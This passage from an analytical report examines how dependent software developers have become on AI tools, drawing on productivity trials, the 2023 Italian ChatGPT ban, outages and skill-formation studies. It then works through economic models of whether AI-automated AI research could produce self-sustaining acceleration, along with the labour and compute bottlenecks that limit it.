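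METR has also tried to estimate time savings without taking tools away, by examining transcripts of people's sessions with Claude Code. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) puts the saving at between 1.5 and 13 times, though this could be off by a factor of two to three in either direction. METR treats the estimate as a loose upper limit because people give agents some jobs they would never have done by hand, and doing those jobs with an agent doesn't really save the hours they would have taken.

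The refusals to work without AI are mostly evidence of what developers believe and prefer. A developer who won't spend 20 hours on a job that takes two with AI can usually still do it. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. And developers can be wrong about the tools, as in the first trial, where they believed AI was helping them while it was slowing them down.

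### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the ban about four weeks later. Users did not choose to give up the tool, so a study of the ban avoids the problem of volunteers dropping out.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

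effect = (change in Italy) − (change in France and Portugal)

If activity had fallen by 10% in Italy and by 4% in the other two countries, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of about 6%. The method assumes that without a ban, activity would have changed by the same amount in all three countries.

Bonabi and colleagues estimate that losing ChatGPT reduced developers' output, measured in new projects, commits and pull requests, by 6.4%. Developers' uptake of new programming languages also fell by 8.4%. Output fell most among the least experienced developers. These figures are averages over everyone in the sample, including people who had never used ChatGPT. If, say, a third of Italian developers were using it, the average loss per user would have been about 19%.

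*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) studied the same Italian ban on ChatGPT and got a different result. It compared over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before and after the ban began. Experienced developers produced about as much as before, apart from a small drop in routine work such as closing bug reports. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days.

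The studies may disagree partly because they differ in length. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short, because software goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. In a longer study, however, other differences between the countries have more time to affect the result. The choice of measure also matters. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported that developers who belonged to an organisation were about 50% less likely to publish a release in the first two working days, and then quickly recovered.

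Beginners could conceivably have done better without the ChatGPT of 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time.

Neither study says much about losing the agents of 2026. ChatGPT was about four months old when the ban began, and companies had not yet planned their staffing or deadlines around it. The ban also covered only one product. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard still worked, and people could reach ChatGPT itself through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. (Bonabi and colleagues checked for such workarounds and think they made little difference.)

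Later tools have also changed programmers' output much more. If withdrawal simply reversed the gains that Demirer and colleagues measured, developers who had only autocomplete would make 29% fewer commits. Developers who also had agents would make 64% fewer commits and 23% fewer releases. These losses would be larger if they had to maintain code they hadn't read.

### What outages show

People lose access to AI more often through outages than through government action. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), the network-testing company Ookla measured outages using Downdetector, a website where people report faulty online services. Ookla counted a "disruption day" whenever reports about a service exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had six disruption days between them in the first quarter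 of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

Part of this rise reflects growing use. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* notes that Claude had almost no reports in early 2025. Those months lowered its median, so once Claude had many more users, a smaller fault could count as a disruption. The figures also measure complaints rather than lost work.

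Economists found that US stock trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level during ChatGPT outages, according to Singapore Management University. This suggests that some investors were using ChatGPT to decide what to trade, though many may have just traded a few hours later. Short outages mostly show the effects of having to wait for the tool.

There seems to be no similar estimate for programmers in 2025 or 2026, but a researcher could make one from commits, using the method in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026). The paper compares a stock's trading in each five-minute interval of 21 ChatGPT outages with its trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

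Longer gaps give people time to change how they work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) followed ten heavy users in South Korea who kept a diary while going without language models for four working days. They postponed some tasks, dropped others and accepted a lower standard in their writing. Some asked colleagues for help, and two found this more useful than the AI. The sample is tiny and limited to people who already relied on AI, but the study shows how the effects of losing AI can go unrecorded. People who postpone work and catch up four days later lose little output, and they may never report the tasks they drop.

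### Learning to program with AI

Over several years, the loss from taking AI tools away depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how well developers learn something new with AI help in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

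PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because developers without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. AI users were not significantly faster on average, because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

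Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
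| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Developers who used AI to understand the library scored about as well as those who had no AI. This supports the main reply to the worry about lost skills, which is that the harm comes from handing over the thinking rather than from AI itself. But the groups were very small, and the developers chose their own way of working, so perhaps the more curious ones would have learned more with any tool.

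Experiments that assign participants a way of using AI avoid this problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on a later exam than those who had practised without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did even better during practice than those with the ordinary chatbot, and their exam results were not detectably worse than those of students without AI.

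In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novice programmers built a program with AI and later had to repair it without it. Some could use the AI freely, while others had to explain its code before they could continue. The two groups' programs were equally good. But *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) reports that 77% of the unrestricted users failed at the repair, compared with 39% of those who had to explain the code. The added step helped a lot, though a 39% failure rate is still high.

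Using AI for a task can weaken people's memory of their work for at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a programming task and students without it scored 69%. Right after the task, 48% of the AI users could accurately recall a line of the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the others. On a quiz about their work 48 hours later, the AI users scored 39% and the others scored 52%.

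Loss of motivation may explain part of such results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some people use AI on a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning. In their better-controlled experiment with fractions, these people solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had AI. Among the AI users, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% and were more likely to skip problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants weren't paid more for correct answers, so a programmer with a deadline might try harder than they did.

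Other trials find no harm, or even a benefit. Fan cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the comparison group. Most of the gain remained a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no sign of harm after the assistant was removed, although its follow-up questions came straight after the task and concerned the same problem. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is weakening skills across the population, because the experiments are small and the large datasets don't test how people perform without AI.

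All these trials concern people who are learning something. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is thinner, and the best-known example comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, experienced doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several reasons to doubt this evidence: the colonoscopy study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' skill did not clearly decline.

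A company that lost its agents in 2026 could therefore probably still rely on its senior programmers, though they might be slow at first. It should worry more about recent recruits who have always let an agent find the errors. Their output with AI would not reveal the problem. In the logic-puzzle experiment *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people later did worse alone than their scores with AI had suggested.

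### Losing one supplier

The Italian ban and most outages took away only one AI supplier. A company that depends heavily on AI may be able to switch to another, so these cases provide little evidence of what would happen if it lost AI altogether.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that two products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, accounted for 70% of spending on coding tools. Anthropic also received 55% of what businesses spent on direct access to language models, while OpenAI received 31% and Google 9%. The figures come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic.

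Even these shares may understate the concentration. About $10 billion of the coding money went to independent companies such as Cursor, but the developers in METR's first trial mostly used Cursor to run Anthropic's models. A company that buys tools from two sellers may lose both at once if they run on the same model.

But a large market share only shows that customers prefer a product, and the alternative may be nearly as good. Ookla's figures suggest that a second supplier would often help. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026, so it had no disruption on at least 37 of the 39 days when Claude was disrupted. Switching still takes work because, as Rojas points out, teams build their tests, review process and internal tools around one model.

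Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another fallback that no supplier can withdraw. The largest ones need expensive servers, and open-weight models generally perform worse than the best closed models, but a company that lost access to every closed model could use them instead of writing all its code by hand again. Rojas reports that some teams keep free, downloadable coding agents in reserve. These agents work as a fallback only if their models can also run without the usual supplier, since a free agent may still send every request to a closed model.

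### Which kind of dependence the evidence supports

Of the four relations between a tool and a piece of work, the evidence best supports the one about time and money: many programmers now need AI to get the same results without spending more of either. The size of that need is uncertain. For a chatbot in 2023, the need was a few per cent at most on average, and experienced developers in early 2025 may have been better off without AI. The need is probably much larger for the agents of 2026, but the people who would lose most without them are also the least willing to join a trial that would measure it.

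People clearly use AI to make software, but finished software needs AI to run only if it calls a model. None of this evidence shows that AI is irreplaceable. Developers in METR's study completed many tasks without it, and Italian programmers kept working during the ban. The skill trials give a reason to think that replacing AI could become harder as more people learn to program by delegating to it. There are no comparable trials for chip design.

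## When AI that improves AI would keep speeding up

The argument's last premise is that AI improves AI strongly enough to keep speeding up progress. If agents doubled a laboratory's output once and for all, progress would be faster than before, but no faster in the second year of using agents than in the first.

People who argue about this premise often merge four ideas, which Cunningham and colleagues define separately:

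- A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output today becomes one of its inputs tomorrow.
- AI research is *automatable* when AI can make improvements on its own that are at least as good as human researchers' and cost no more. A company might still employ people to make them, for instance because of regulation.
- *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power.
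- An *intelligence explosion* means that AI capability goes to infinity in a finite time.

A feedback loop can be too weak to matter, and even fully automated research can slow down if the remaining problems get harder faster than the AI gets better. Many writers also use "explosion" more loosely. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. (The authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.)

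### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the automation of research. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026).

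A toy model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), makes the gap in this argument easy to see. Imagine a fixed stock of computers that can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After enough papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling takes more papers than the one before, because the easy discoveries come first. The outcome depends on how many more:

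| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, if they triple each time | Months | Papers needed, if they rise by half each time | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

In both cases, every generation of AI produces a better one, as Good supposed. But if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, the doublings take longer and longer, and ten of them take about 19 years. If the number rises by only half each time, the doublings speed up, and ten take less than eight months. If it exactly doubled, every doubling would take the same time, because the AI workforce doubles too.

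Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong. For the same reason, an AI system that has improved its successor several times in a row may be in either column. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, makes the same point about demonstrations that cover only a few generations.

Still, progress can start out very fast even if it then slows down. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the last. AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first year, which could be alarming.

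The faster case in the table also implies infinite efficiency after exactly eight months, because all the later doublings together take no longer than that. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. The usual equations allow it partly because they leave out what he calls the generation time, the time one trip round the loop takes. If every generation takes at least a week, a year holds at most 52, and 52 finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Each improvement could still be larger in percentage terms than the one before, so progress could keep accelerating without becoming an explosion in the strict sense.

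An explosion requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. If the first generation took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, they would all fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could make generations arbitrarily short, so self-sustaining acceleration is more useful to test for.

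### Jones's equation with AI added

Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. For AI, one way to write it is

g = δR^λ / A^β

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A rose 700-fold. The growth rate of A is g, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort raises g. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5, quadrupling efficiency halves its growth rate if research effort stays the same.

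If research effort stays constant, progress in this equation slows whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this is normal in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which have needed ever more research to keep improving at the same rate.

AI changes this because efficiency now affects research effort. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of each step is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of the whole loop is the product of these elasticities, because each step acts on the result of the step before. Suppose that 1% more efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and that each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to research effort. Then 1% more efficiency adds 2 × 0.3 = 0.6% to research effort. If either step had no effect,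 more efficiency would add nothing to research effort.

Let y be the response of capability to efficiency, and x the response of research effort to capability. A 1% rise in efficiency lowers the growth rate by β%, because the next ideas are harder to find. It also adds xy% to research effort, which raises the growth rate by λxy%. Progress therefore accelerates if λxy is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues use:

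(λ/β) × x × y > 1

The ratio λ/β is called the return to research. We can calculate it from past growth rates, because growth stays steady only when extra effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. That happens when λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

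### Putting in the numbers

Cunningham and colleagues adopt an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. They assume that research effort, which combines staff and computing power, also tripled each year. Together, these rates imply a return to research of 1.

To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmark scores. Doubling a model's training compute has typically added about 4.5 points. The model works in natural logarithms, so the relevant figure is the gain from multiplying compute by 2.72, which is 6.5 points. If a better algorithm is worth as much as the compute it saves, y is also 6.5. (A different capability scale would change x and y in opposite directions and leave their product the same.)

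Nobody has measured x, the rise in research effort for each extra ECI point, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the speed-up to continue. With a return of 1, the condition is 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed 0.154. They round this to a 15% gain per point, though a logarithmic gain of 0.154 is closer to 17%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

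They then compare this threshold with a rough estimate of what has happened. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the product is

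1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

A loop of this strength could still eventually more than double the pace of progress, if the elasticities stayed constant and people and compute kept growing. Each 1% gain in efficiency would add enough research effort to produce another 0.56% gain, which would lead to another 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If people and compute stopped growing, progress would slow down.

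The result is sensitive to the return to research, as well as to the gain over the 16 points:

| Gain in research effort over 16 ECI points | Product if the return to research is 1 | Product if the return is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 12-fold | 1.01 | 2.02 |

With the fourfold gain, the product would pass 1 if the return to research doubled, and a return of about 1.8 would be enough. Some published estimates are that high. Cunningham and colleagues list one in which efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would make the return 2.1. In another estimate, efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale of training, which would make the return 0.83 and the product 0.47. The return could also have fallen recently, because research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation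 assumes. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months.

The fourfold gain is probably too high. It comes from people's own estimates, and such estimates proved badly wrong in METR's first trial. It also describes staff productivity, while research effort includes the compute for experiments. If labour makes up a third of research effort, roughly its share of the cost of developing models in one estimate, making that labour four times as productive would raise research effort only about 1.6-fold, which gives the first row of the table. The dates also don't match perfectly, because the survey appeared in the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points lead up to Opus 4.8.

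But 9% is an average, and the latest points may be worth much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would be worth twice the average, and the product would be 1.13 today, even though it averages 0.56 over the period. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past year or so as a whole than about the most recent models.

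Passing 1 would not guarantee lasting acceleration, because the elasticities can fall again. AI may improve some algorithms much more than others. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI nearly eliminates the compute one of them needs, total compute use falls by almost half and then stays there until somebody improves the other process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a similar threshold from a separate model, in which acceleration ends once further progress becomes hard enough. In that model, spending more on research can make progress faster without bringing the loop closer to the threshold. A steep rise in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that the threshold has been crossed.

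### If AI did all the research

Forethought's 2025 estimate is more favourable to acceleration, mainly because it concerns a later stage. Eth and Davidson assume AI already does all AI research and the amount of hardware is fixed. Doubling efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, which doubles research effort. In the notation above, x × y equals 1, so progress accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1.

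They estimate the return in several fields, measured as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. For image recognition the central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. For computer chess it is 0.8, and for software that solves a standard kind of logic problem it is 3.5. A cruder estimate for algorithms in general is 4, which comes from dividing a 28% yearly improvement by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers.

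Eth and Davidson then adjust these estimates, most of which leave out improvements made after a model's main training, as well as entirely new abilities. Including both raises the return to between 1 and 4. But researchers' computing power was also growing in the years the estimates cover, and this probably explains some of the progress. With fixed hardware, Forethought's best guess falls to between about 0.5 and 2. At the bottom of this range each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at the top it takes 29% less time. These adjustments are mostly judgement, and together they matter more than the differences between most of the fields.

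Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 would put fully automated research exactly on the threshold. Using the image-recognition figure of 1.4 instead would raise their product for 2026 only to 0.79. So the two calculations differ more in how much of the research they assume AI is doing than in how quickly they assume ideas get harder to find.

Chan and colleagues also consider full automation, using estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They start from the recent pace, at which software improvements double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Using the average of the estimates, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before, and progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

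This projection depends on λ and β separately as well as on their ratio, and the average λ is 1.40. Taken literally, that value means doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, which Jones's version of the equation rules out. With λ at 1 and the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years, which is a modest change. The uncertainty about the return is more serious, because the plausible range extends well below 1 for two of the three areas. Chan and colleagues accept that AI had not reached the threshold when they wrote, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

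### More researchers or better ones

In Forethought's toy model, the number of AI researchers grows but their ability stays the same. Ord calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and points out that it isn't really a model of rising intelligence. Eth and Davidson do include new abilities in their estimate of the return, but they convert them into an equivalent gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary to some degree. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit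 of computing power. If AI gets better at a task it can already do, that counts as efficiency, though most people wouldn't use the word that way.

Self-sustaining acceleration then requires both to improve fast enough. Suppose that efficiency soars, but people still have to do a tenth of the work and nothing else can substitute for that work. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, even with unlimited AI labour. Suppose instead that AI becomes able to do every task but gets no more efficient. If the company's computers can do the work of 1,000 researchers, it gains only the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, while ideas keep getting harder to find.

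Each part has its own return, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides its growth rate, 0.92, by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86 (both in logarithmic units), and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that AI completes half the time. This has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software. From how long METR's test tasks take people, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting return for capability is 3.45.

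The capability figure is far above the threshold and the efficiency figure is barely above it, but both are very uncertain. Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the 49% depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws, which is a sturdier finding. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

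Chan and colleagues estimate that METR's horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, which is faster than Tadepalli assumes. The faster rate would raise the capability return in his model, but that would make little difference while efficiency limits the loop. News of a steep fall in the cost of running AI at a given level of performance would matter more.

### Assumptions behind the different answers

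| Source | Question | Research that AI can do | Figure to compare with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Is progress self-sustaining now? | Some | 0.56 |
| Forethought | Would it be, after full automation? | All | About 0.5 to 2 |
| Chan and colleagues | Would it be, after full automation? | All | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Tadepalli | Would it be eventually, if recent trends continued? | A growing share, but never all | 1.07 for efficiency, 3.45 for capability |

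Most of these figures could be right at the same time. A loop can be too weak to keep speeding up in 2026, when people still do much of the research, and become strong enough as AI takes over more of it. Tadepalli's model allows lasting acceleration without full automation, because people can concentrate on the shrinking share of the work that remains. He and Forethought disagree about whether gains in ability and gains in numbers are interchangeable. If they are, fast progress in one can make up for slow progress in the other, and acceleration is easier to reach.

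The choice of efficiency measure can also change which side of the threshold the estimate falls on. The size of an AI workforce depends on the computing power needed to run a model, but most estimates of the return use the computing power needed to train one. Tadepalli's main source tracks running costs, using the prices of open-weight models that reach the same score on a test of graduate-level science. That source alone would give an efficiency return of 1.36. Because the data cover few models and a short period, he combined them with three estimates based on training, which lowered the return to 1.07.

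A calculation for one company may also miss part of the loop, because companies learn from each other. In Burtsev's model, a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together when none would do so alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a loop of strength 0.7 and each passes on improvements that add 0.4 to the other's, the combined loop has a strength of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 is based on a survey of Anthropic staff, but the return to research used to calculate it comes from industry-wide growth rates, so it is hard to say how much of this shared learning the figure already includes.

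All four calculations use growth rates from years when AI companies were rapidly adding computing power, but self-sustaining acceleration is defined as acceleration that continues when computing power is fixed. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it doesn't. If researchers found many of their best ideas only because each generation of models was much larger than the last, the return to research with a fixed stock of computers would be lower than any of the four historical estimates.

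## What could hold the loop back

AI research needs labour, computing power and data. If AI makes one of these plentiful, progress comes to depend on whichever is still scarce. How much this matters depends on how easily the plentiful input can replace the scarce one, and most of the disagreement is about that.

### The work that people still do

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the whole job becomes

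1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Here p is the share of the time that this part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If coding is half of research time and becomes 8 times faster, research becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research would go only twice as fast, because people would still spend as long as before deciding what to try and working out what the results mean.

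The gain shrinks again between research and better AI. In an example from *My picture of the present in AI*, engineers work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the labour, and improving algorithms also requires computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data.

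Amdahl's law assumes that a job always needs its parts in the same proportions. Research is more flexible, since a researcher who can produce code easily can try ten ideas crudely instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Tadepalli allows for this by setting the elasticity of substitution between research tasks at 0.61, where Amdahl's law in effect sets it at zero. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, this raises the limit on research from 10 times its old pace to about 370 times. Because the limit depends so heavily on the elasticity, which is uncertain, it doesn't tell us much about where progress would stop.

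### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. This figure measures how much code they produced, not how quickly they wrote it, so it isn't the speedup that Amdahl's law requires. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, researchers who spent half their time coding and became eight times faster at it would produce only 1.8 times as much code, because they would have no use for more.

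Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher, tried to work out what the eightfold increase does imply. In his simplest model, research output is the square root of code times other work. Eight times as much code and the same amount of other work then give √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. He also varies the elasticity of substitution between the two, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that they always divide their time in the way that gets the most research done. His equations give these results:

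| Elasticity between code and other work | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The last column hardly changes. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their day for other things. If it is a good substitute, they shift time into coding, so a smaller speed-up would explain the same amount of code. The calculation counts only AI's help with code, so the true figure could be higher.

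Most objections are to the 8, not the formula. AI may use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's first trial completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were about 1.8 times as long when they could use it (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves about 4.4, which lowers the research speed-up to 2.1. Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the growth. Code per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and then more than tripled by mid-2026.

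People also use AI to write things they would never have written by hand. The formula partly accounts for this, because each extra line is worth less than the one before. But it assumes that researchers stop when more code is no longer worth their time, and they may continue because coding with agents is fun or because their employer counts lines of code. AI may also help most with low-stakes code, which was already worth less.

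Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, combines the first two objections. If AI is 1.5 times as wordy and half the code has very little value, the real increase is only about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of 1.6. Rush also thinks Kwa draws too much from a single measure. Kwa still thinks the speed-up from coding agents is probably more than 2, with a central guess of 2.5. Given these objections, anything from about 1.5 to 3 seems believable.

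Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the overall pace of its progress. This doesn't contradict Kwa, because he estimates how much faster the researchers work, and progress also depends on their computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

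If labour becomes 2.8 times as productive and compute stays the same, research progresses about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, labour would have to become 3.5 times as productive.

The human share of the work isn't fixed, which is the best reply to the argument from human work. A ceiling of 2 applies only while people do the other half themselves, and AI has begun to help with that half. The evidence on how well it helps is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another that found AI weak both at judging what is worth doing and at carrying it out. In the AI companies' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

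### Computing power for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether a new training method will work until they train a model with it, which ties up chips. If AI agents produce ten times as many ideas, a laboratory with the same number of chips must either test each idea with a tenth of the computing power or leave nine out of ten untested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace this experimental compute. They looked at how companies responded to prices. If computing becomes cheaper compared with researchers, and companies respond by buying far more computing per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes. The equation they fitted is

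ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, r is the price of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each for one company in one year.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour at 2.58, which would make it easy to substitute one for the other. But the most useful experiments may be those close in size to the largest models, and these need more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

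The two results differ because one uses the price of compute, which fell steeply, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests that computing can replace labor if its price was falling, but that labor can't replace computing if the price was rising.

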